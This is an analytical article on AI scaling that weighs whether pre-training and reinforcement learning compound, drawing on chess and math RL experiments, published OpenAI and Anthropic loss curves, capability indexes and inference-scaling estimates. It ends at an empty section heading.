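To see whether the pattern extended beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved 14 copies of the model, called checkpoints, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same further training, which consisted of a short final phase of pre-training, fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions, and up to 3,000 steps of RL on 24,900 mathematics problems.

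They tested the results on 500 held-out problems. Checkpoints with lower pre-training loss again scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training tokens. The researchers call this early evidence, which seems right, because all 14 checkpoints came from one pre-training run of one model. They are therefore not independent, and the experiment can't show the effect of model size. It does show that the pattern also occurs outside an artificial language of chess moves.

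### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the law. Suppose a weak base model scores 0.30 and a strong one scores 0.40 with the smaller of two RL budgets. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in RL from that budget adds 0.05 to the weak model's score and 0.08 to the strong model's. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the gains are 0.10 for the weak model and 0.16 for the strong one.

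| | Smaller RL budget | 100 times as much RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Strong base model | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Better pre-training alone adds 0.10, and so does more RL alone. If the two gains simply added together, the strong model with the larger RL budget would score 0.50. It scores 0.56, and the extra 0.06 is the effect of compounding. Compared by column, the strong model's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.16 with the larger RL budget, so more RL increases the gain from better pre-training.

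Most of the effect in this example would remain if gains were measured in log-odds. RL adds 0.44 to the weak model's log-odds of success and 0.65 to the strong model's. If the gains from the two stages simply added in log-odds, the last score would be about 0.51, so roughly 0.05 of the 0.06 effect remains.

The two slopes in the invented example differ by 0.03, a fairly large interaction by the standards of the chess study. In that study, the slope changed by 0.017 for each tenfold increase in pre-training tokens, so the strong model would need about 60 times as many tokens as a weak model of the same size to produce that difference.

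### Larger models

The chess models are tiny, but Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran a related experiment on models that people actually use. They took seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and gave them RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate on 500 problems they had held back, and found that it followed

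log(error rate) = −k(N) log C + E(N)

where C is RL compute and N is model size. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the efficiency of learning. Each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). If the stages stacked on this scale, k would be the same for every model. It rose with size according to

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

so that a model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate. One of the fits for the base models put K_max at 0.135 and N₀ at 13.1 billion. On those figures, a tenfold increase in RL cuts the error rate by about 1% for the smallest model, 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 32-billion and 23% for the 72-billion. The advantage of a larger model is substantial at first but levels off above 32 billion parameters. At small RL budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because the same compute paid for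 more training steps.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, but with a lower maximum efficiency. According to comparable fits for the instruction-tuned versions, a tenfold increase in RL would cut the largest Llama model's error rate by about 16% and the largest Qwen model's by about 21%. These two models are almost the same size, so something else about their training must also affect how much they gain from RL.

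Training all the models on the same problems favoured the larger ones. The problems were ordered by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them, and many would have been too hard for the smallest models to learn from. A developer with a weak base model would choose easier problems, which might close some of the gap.

### RL from very early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that RL can be useful before pre-training has gone a long way, contrary to a strong version of the compounding argument. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They applied RL directly to checkpoints from throughout the run, without fine-tuning first, and continued until scores stopped improving.

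After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as the standard sequence of fine-tuning on a single worked solution per problem and then running RL. But for some checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, RL worked with some random seeds and failed with others, and the 18% figure comes from runs that succeeded. This fits the proposed mechanism, because when successes are rare, whether RL gets started depends partly on luck.

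RL from these checkpoints was less effective on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the base model. First, they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL, which is consistent with stacking. Next, they mixed another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, into the smaller model's pre-training, and its gain from RL became substantially larger.

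The extra data helped RL more than the larger model did, even though it added only about 20% to the original model's pre-training compute, while the larger model took about four times as much compute as the original. One possible reason is that the larger model had too little data. It was trained on about 12 tokens per parameter, below the common rule of thumb of 20, while the smaller one was trained on 50. Shen and colleagues also found that tokens mattered more than model size. These results suggest that RL benefits mainly from the content of the pre-training data, especially material related to the task, and only indirectly from the amount of pre-training compute. A laboratory could therefore get some of the same benefit by improving its data without enlarging its pre-training runs.

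### Does the interaction survive in log-odds?

Shen and colleagues measured g in points of pass@1, which tends to make stages that merely stack look as if they compound. Their straight line approximates part of an S-shaped curve, and they derived its slope:

slope = γ ln(10) × (R − R₀) ÷ (A − R₀) × (A − R)

where γ is the steepness of the curve, R₀ the score before RL, and A the ceiling. The slope is small near the start, largest halfway up, and small again near the ceiling. If R₀ is close to 0 and A is 1, it is proportional to R(1 − R). That product is 0.09 for a model scoring 10% and 0.24 for one scoring 40%. The better model would gain points 2.7 times as fast even if RL added exactly the same amount to both models' log-odds.

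We can make a rough check because Shen and colleagues published the fitted f(L) for several reference amounts of RL. For any pre-training loss L, the fits at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations give the score before and after a hundredfold increase in RL.

| Pre-training loss | Score at 10¹⁸ | Score at 10²⁰ | Points per tenfold RL | Log-odds per tenfold RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 0.27 |
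| 0.55 | 9.1% | 14.2% | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 16.6% | 24.2% | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | 32.4% | 43.1% | 5.4 | 0.23 |

As pre-training improves, the gain in points triples, but the gain in log-odds falls slightly, whereas compounding would require it to rise. On this check, the compounding in the chess study comes from the choice of scale. The calculation is approximate because it averages over models of different sizes, and because the smaller models' RL runs probably stopped well short of 10²⁰ operations, so their scores there would be extrapolated from a fitted line.

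The Qwen2.5 results hold up better. Tan and colleagues published each model's score after RL and, for five of the seven sizes, an estimate of the most that RL could add. Subtracting that estimate from the score gives a rough score before RL, which we can use to calculate the gain in log-odds.

| Model size | Rough score before RL | Score after RL | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11% | 18% | 0.6 |
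| 7 billion | 15% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 20% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 32 billion | 21% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 72 billion | 30% | 61% | 1.3 |

Here the larger models gain more from RL even in log-odds, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The estimates of what RL could add use only the first 30% of training, so the small drop at 72 billion may be estimation error. The difference between 3 billion and 32 billion is probably too large for that, but it could partly reflect the choice of training problems.

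### Near the ceiling, and far above the tested range

Both laws apply only while scores are still rising steadily. On the easiest chess puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models had low slopes despite their extensive pre-training. A developer who tested only on easy problems might therefore conclude that better pre-training made RL less productive.

The straight line can also fail without much warning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and a saturating curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics problems stayed close to the straight line, but the run that also included some programming problems flattened, and the line increasingly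 overestimated its scores.

The ceiling on a model's performance under RL may matter more to a developer than how fast RL improves the model at first. Shen and colleagues could estimate this ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter models, which they trained for long enough. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss. If they are right, no amount of RL would have brought the weakest of these models level with the best. That gives a developer a reason to improve pre-training, whether or not the two stages compound in log-odds.

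The chess study's largest pre-training budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute for MAI-Thinking-1's base model. Its numerical results are unlikely to carry over to language models of that size. Chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and requires no general knowledge. Extra data also reduced the loss much faster in the study than it usually does for language. Tan and colleagues' Qwen models are far closer to commercial size. The advantage of starting RL from a bigger model had almost stopped growing between their two largest models, at 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

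## The case that pre-training sets the level

In the experiments with smaller models, a base model with a lower pre-training loss usually stayed ahead after RL, whether or not it gained more from RL. Compounding may therefore not be needed to explain the gains, if pre-training largely determines how able a model can become and the later stages bring that ability out. Pachocki made this argument in November 2026 and supported it with figures that OpenAI had not shared before. They show OpenAI's base models improving unusually fast in 2026, when the company's models solved famous problems in mathematics, but very little between 2023 and late 2025, when the finished models improved a great deal.

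### Prediction and compression

Pachocki describes pre-training as training a compressor, a program that stores data in less space, and notes that this is equivalent to training a predictor. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains why. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a compressor that uses the model can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Better predictions therefore make a smaller file. The pre-training loss is the average number of bits per token. Developers usually calculate it with natural logarithms, and multiplying that figure by 1.44 converts it to bits.

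A compressor can save some space by learning common words and recurring phrases, but to save more, it has to capture what the text is about. A model that can add can better predict the number after "4,812 plus 3,977 is", and one that can infer a function's purpose can better predict its last line. On this view, general intelligence develops during pre-training because it improves prediction.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's first reasoning experiments, in 2023, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He attributes progress over several years mainly to growing computing power, and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Raschka thinks pre-training gives a model its knowledge. In his view, fine-tuning and RL then let the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets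 the model use it.

RL still matters under this argument, because a base model alone is poor at long problems. But the argument implies that RL on a weak base model will level off below what the same RL achieves on a strong one. The ceilings that Shen and colleagues estimated for their smallest chess models are consistent with this, since models with lower loss had higher ceilings.

### OpenAI's loss curve

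OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of its base models on code held out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the later figures.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity of base model | Typical probability of the correct token |
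|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

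These small gains multiply over a long passage. GPT-6.2 Astra's average loss per token is about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 15, so the newer model gives the exact passage about three million times the probability (e¹⁵). It does not solve problems three million times as often, because there are many ways to write a correct program and GPT-4 could already write some of them. Still, a small drop in average loss could lead a model to occasionally write a long piece of correct work that it would otherwise almost never write. RL could then make such work common.

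Nearly all the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier, and improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The main exception before then was GPT-4.5, which had a larger pre-training run.

### The link with mathematics

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post links the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which is also GPT-6.2 Astra's figure. The LessWrong user gw (2026) infers in *gw's Shortform*, from the labels on OpenAI's chart, that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pre-training.

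Two remarks in *An Alien Mind* make the link more plausible. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research "with additional focus", but was not prioritizing this. If so, the results came more from general improvement than from a special effort on mathematics. He also wrote that, as pre-training improved, models became much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. Longer thinking can't explain that gain, but RL might explain some of it if he was describing finished models, because RL can also improve a model's immediate answers.

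OpenAI also reported that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so a developer can't lower the loss by giving the model more time to think. This makes loss a fairly clean measure of what pre-training contributes, but it also means that loss can't measure any ability that comes from thinking for longer.

An obvious weakness of the link is that OpenAI drew it after the results were known. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The timing also doesn't match closely. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, about six months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, though internal models can be months ahead of released ones. And with only one such transition at one company, we can't separate the effect of a lower loss from that of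 any RL and inference compute OpenAI added at the same time.

### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR two days after OpenAI's post, measured the change in trend by plotting log-perplexity against release date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before.

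They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper, because that model's loss was lower still. The ratio is less certain than the change. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

The sudden bend in the graph may come from how the models were measured. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that its shape was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the trend. A small test set may well be unrepresentative, but every model was scored on the same test code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the scores in a similar way and would not by itself produce a sudden bend.

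A more specific concern is that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than the graph shows. This could make progress between 2023 and 2024 look too slow. It would not explain why loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4o to o3, or why it fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

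gw offers a more ordinary explanation, that two years of delayed work arrived at once. OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pre-training runs since GPT-4o, but its researchers kept finding better methods, and it kept acquiring processors. Around March 2026 it had a new model, which it called Spud internally. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then enlarge pre-training again with processors it already had.

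gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others need to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out of the report. It fits both the timing and SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI's large pre-training runs had stalled. If it is right, the steep line is partly a process of catching up, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying rate. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it.

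gw's explanation does not weaken the case that pre-training drove the gains of 2026, because delayed work would still be pre-training work. But it leaves open how much of the gains came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability. A falling loss is therefore much stronger evidence that the pre-training stage contributed than that bigger pre-training budgets did.

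### Ability scores without a matching break

If pre-training sets the level of ability, a sevenfold acceleration in pre-training should be visible in the finished models' abilities. The best general measure of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the trend of either ECI or METR's own index.

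OpenAI's ECI scores accelerated much earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist dates the change to mid-to-late 2024 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year. The first reasoning models appeared then, and the slope roughly doubled. So ability began to rise faster while the loss was nearly flat, and did not visibly speed up again when the loss began to fall quickly. A strict version of the pre-training explanation predicts the opposite in both periods.

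Kaplan makes a similar objection with individual models, using Anthropic's internal version of ECI. On that scale, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, though their base models had almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that we can roughly predict a model's minimum ability from its loss, but not how far it could exceed that minimum.

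A defender of Pachocki's view could reply that o3 and GPT-4.5 differ in RL as well as pre-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison because neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. This supports a weaker claim, that a better base model gives a better finished model if the later training is similar. But going from GPT-4o to o3, with hardly any change in loss, brought more than twice the gain from GPT-4.5's larger pre-training.

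These scores again cover three of the four models needed to test for compounding. If the gains from GPT-4.5's pre-training and o3's later training added together on this scale, a model with both would score about 159. Later OpenAI models scored higher, but they differ from these three in too many ways to serve as the fourth.

A given fall in loss seems to have brought at most about half as much measured ability in 2026 as it did for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.141 lower than o3's, about five times that difference, so the same rate would have added about 50 points. It scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3, and some of that gain probably came from further RL. The estimate is rough because the earlier rate comes from a single pair of models that may have differed in other ways.

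METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason on 5 December, in a short note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. As Techkoll explains, they think models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses them well keeps making progress as its reasoning gets longer, while one that uses them poorly gets stuck or repeats itself. Both ECI and METR's index let models write as much as is useful, so an improvement in either respect raises the score.

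On this hypothesis, the gains in OpenAI's models came mainly from better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and mainly from better base models in 2026. Overall performance could then rise steadily even though the source of the gains had changed. Evaluators could test this by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens, or by allowing none for reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that restriction should have risen faster in 2026 than in the two years before. Pachocki's remark that models became much smarter without written reasoning is some evidence for this, but he gave no scores.

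The indexes may also be flawed. Pachocki prefers loss partly because benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks. An index built from benchmarks could therefore miss an acceleration in the hardest kinds of work, such as mathematical research. That is a reasonable concern about ECI in 2026, but it does not explain the earlier period, when the scores rose and the loss hardly changed.

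### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan's article also included Anthropic's first published loss curve, so we can check a second company. The table lists the figures that 机器之心 took from the article's charts, along with scores on Anthropic's version of ECI where it gave them.

| Model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
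| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss, which repeats the pattern of GPT-4o and o3. The 2026 models seem to fit the pre-training explanation better, because scores rose as loss fell. Between Fable 5 and the November internal model, the loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by 16 points. Even among these models, though, a lower loss did not always come with a higher score. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score, and Fable 5.2 beat it by 3.6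 points with almost the same loss.

Anthropic's curve bends much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by about 0.016 a year from then until Mythos Preview, and by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The released models of 2026 therefore improved faster than those of the previous two years, and at about the same pace as those of 2023 and early 2024. If we end with the November internal model instead, the last rate is about 0.043 a year, a clearer acceleration. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was relatively flat. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had been catching up on delayed work.

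nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's ability scores had their own break in late 2025, when the slope again roughly doubled. Many people attribute this to AI coding tools speeding up Anthropic's research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. Either way, the break came before most of the fall in loss that Anthropic recorded in 2026.

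The two companies' values can't be compared directly. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but nobody thinks the model from early 2023 is better. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. The units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages three characters, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.3 per character.

Percentage changes aren't safely comparable either. Even a perfect model couldn't predict some parts of any text, such as an arbitrary name a programmer gives a variable. If one test set contains more of this than another, the same improvement will produce a smaller percentage fall on that set. Even the shapes of the two curves are only roughly comparable, because gains may come earlier on one kind of data than on another.

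Developers can also change a model's loss without changing its final ability much. Kaplan's examples, as summarised by 机器之心, include changing how the learning rate is lowered near the end of pre-training, adding other training objectives, and using test data in a format that the model rarely saw in training. A company could also move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, so that a loss measured after pre-training would not reflect it. Kaplan raised these problems because Pachocki had proposed using loss to set limits on AI development. They matter less for historical loss figures, since OpenAI had little reason to make its old models look worse, but changes in method could still affect comparisons between distant generations of models.

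### What a test on code leaves out

OpenAI's test set contains only code from its own projects, so it provides little direct evidence of how well a base model predicts a proof, a legal argument or a description of an experiment. Ord pointed out that developers have also put more emphasis on code in recent training. A base model can then improve much more at predicting code than at predicting other text, and the graph would overstate its general progress. If AI models wrote some of the test code, later base models might also predict it better simply because they were trained on more AI-written code. Either problem could help explain why the loss fell faster than the ability scores rose.

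In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models date from January 2025 to July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the main result was much the same with each, so testing these models on code alone would not have been very misleading.

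Ivanov then fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date in years)

where a, b and c are constants. The constant c measures how much ability rises each year among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

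This is the best available estimate, and it suggests that roughly half of the progress accompanied better base models. Pre-training may have caused less than that. A company with more money or better researchers probably has both a lower loss and better RL, and the formula would count some of the gain from RL as a gain from lower loss. The leading closed models may also have progressed differently, as OpenAI's did when its loss barely changed for almost three years.

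Ivanov's formula also assumes the two contributions add together. It has no term that lets later training add more when the base model is better, so it can't distinguish adding from compounding. If the stages did compound in these models, the formula would split the joint gain between loss and release date without showing that it depended on both.

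## The case that reinforcement learning and longer thinking did most of the work

The pre-training explanation is weakest for the period between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's base models hardly changed in that time, but its finished models went from failing most AIME problems to solving most of them. The obvious alternative explanation is RL, which labs were scaling up quickly from a very small start, and the longer reasoning that came with it.

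The timing of the gains roughly fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after OpenAI announced o1. But April is five months before o1, so either the estimated date is a little early or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

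Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That is a large gain for a training stage that used very little compute at the time, but it combines the effects of RL and of much longer answers.

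### Separating RL from longer answers

Ho and Berg suggested that reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking each accounted for about half of the gain. They compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model whose thinking mode was switched off, and credited the difference to RL. But even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the ordinary one, so some of the half they credited to RL came from longer answers.

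In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data to make the comparison at equal length. The reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord assumed Anthropic had built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode.

When the reasoning model's score is plotted against the number of tokens it writes, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, the results fall close to a straight line, so each doubling in length raises the score by about the same amount. The RL boost is the gap between the two models' scores where the line reaches the older model's answer length, because both models write the same amount there. The inference boost is the further gain along the line from there to the longest answers, which were up to 30 times as long.

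| Test | RL boost | Inference boost | Inference share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest competition problems in MATH) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams modelled on the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the mock AIME, the older model scored so close to zero that a straight line describes the results poorly. When Ord tried S-shaped curves instead, the RL boost was still much smaller than the inference boost.

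The assumption about the starting model looks reasonable, because Anthropic's later figures show the same pre-training loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet did have a better base model, some of the gain attributed to RL would have come from pre-training, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. A bigger problem is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product, and Anthropic may already have used RL to train it. The method would not count any gains from that earlier RL.

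The split also leaves out the score Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get with 30 times as many tokens, which would show how much longer thinking does without the extra RL. If the model couldn't use those tokens productively, then the 28-point inference boost on MATH required both the RL and the longer answers, and can't sensibly be assigned to either one. Ord does not dispute this, and describes RL as teaching the model to use long chains of reasoning productively. The split is therefore more informative about cost than about what caused the gains. A developer pays for RL once, but 30 times as many tokens cost about 30 times as much whenever someone uses the model.

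### What ten times as much RL buys

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed only the effect of a first round of RL. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the return on further rounds from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

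The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. A hundredfold increase in inference is two tenfold increases. To match it, RL needs four, or a 10,000-fold increase. The general rule is

equivalent increase in inference compute = √(increase in RL compute)

so ten times as much RL is worth about three times as much thinking.

The ratio is also about half when measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. Going from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to the log-odds of success, and going from 33% to 66% adds 1.37.

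OpenAI's later graph for o3 extends the RL line. From an early version of o1 to the final version of o3, RL compute increased 10,000-fold and the score on another AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, could also match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received, so the result isn't an independent test of the rule.

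RL may gain so little from added compute partly because each step takes more compute as answers get longer. R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of scores against the logarithm of compute. A laboratory could reduce this effect by controlling answer length during training.

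Ord's paper gives a different reason, which is that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does. But a constant disadvantage raises the compute RL needs at every level without making the line any flatter. Ord has since accepted that this explanation does not quite fit, and thinks growing answer length may explain more.

The paper's most dramatic number, a million-fold increase in RL, is also its least certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much pre-training compute. Two older estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that inference would have to increase about a thousandfold to give the same benefit. Squaring that gives the million-fold increase in RL for one such step, but it also magnifies any error. If the right figure for inference were 300 instead of 1,000, the figure for RL would fall from a million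 to 90,000.

### Does RL help at the same length?

Before Ord published these estimates, two people had objected to the idea that RL mostly enables longer thinking. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that the growth in tokens was a one-off and that further gains would come from more RL.

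Ord answered that the data contradict both. With answers of equal length, RL had added only 4 to 9 points, and each further tenfold increase in RL helped only as much as tripling the number of tokens. Companies that wanted the full benefit of RL would have to keep paying for longer answers.

This answers Hendrycks well for the first reasoning models, but less well for their successors. In the middle of the AIME's range, a tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 points, so a tripling adds about 15. By Ord's numbers, o3 would therefore score about 15 points higher than o1 with the same number of tokens. Most people would call that much better, and the two models were released only a few months apart.

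You's prediction that token use would stop growing has also been fairly accurate for problems of fixed difficulty. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It warns that this estimate may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

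The same article accepts Ord's central point, that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on slopes read from a few points on a company's graphs, and because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. The article also points out that RL made some long tasks possible that earlier models could not complete with any amount of thinking, so for those tasks no amount of extra inference is equivalent to the RL.

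It is also unclear whether more RL makes each extra token more valuable. Ord took the rankings for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to suggest that scores usually rise with inference compute at the same slope from one model to the next. If so, the gains from RL and longer thinking roughly add together on that test. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer models gained more from additional inference compute. Those models also had other improvements, so the result does not isolate the effect of RL.

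### Longer thinking or longer tasks

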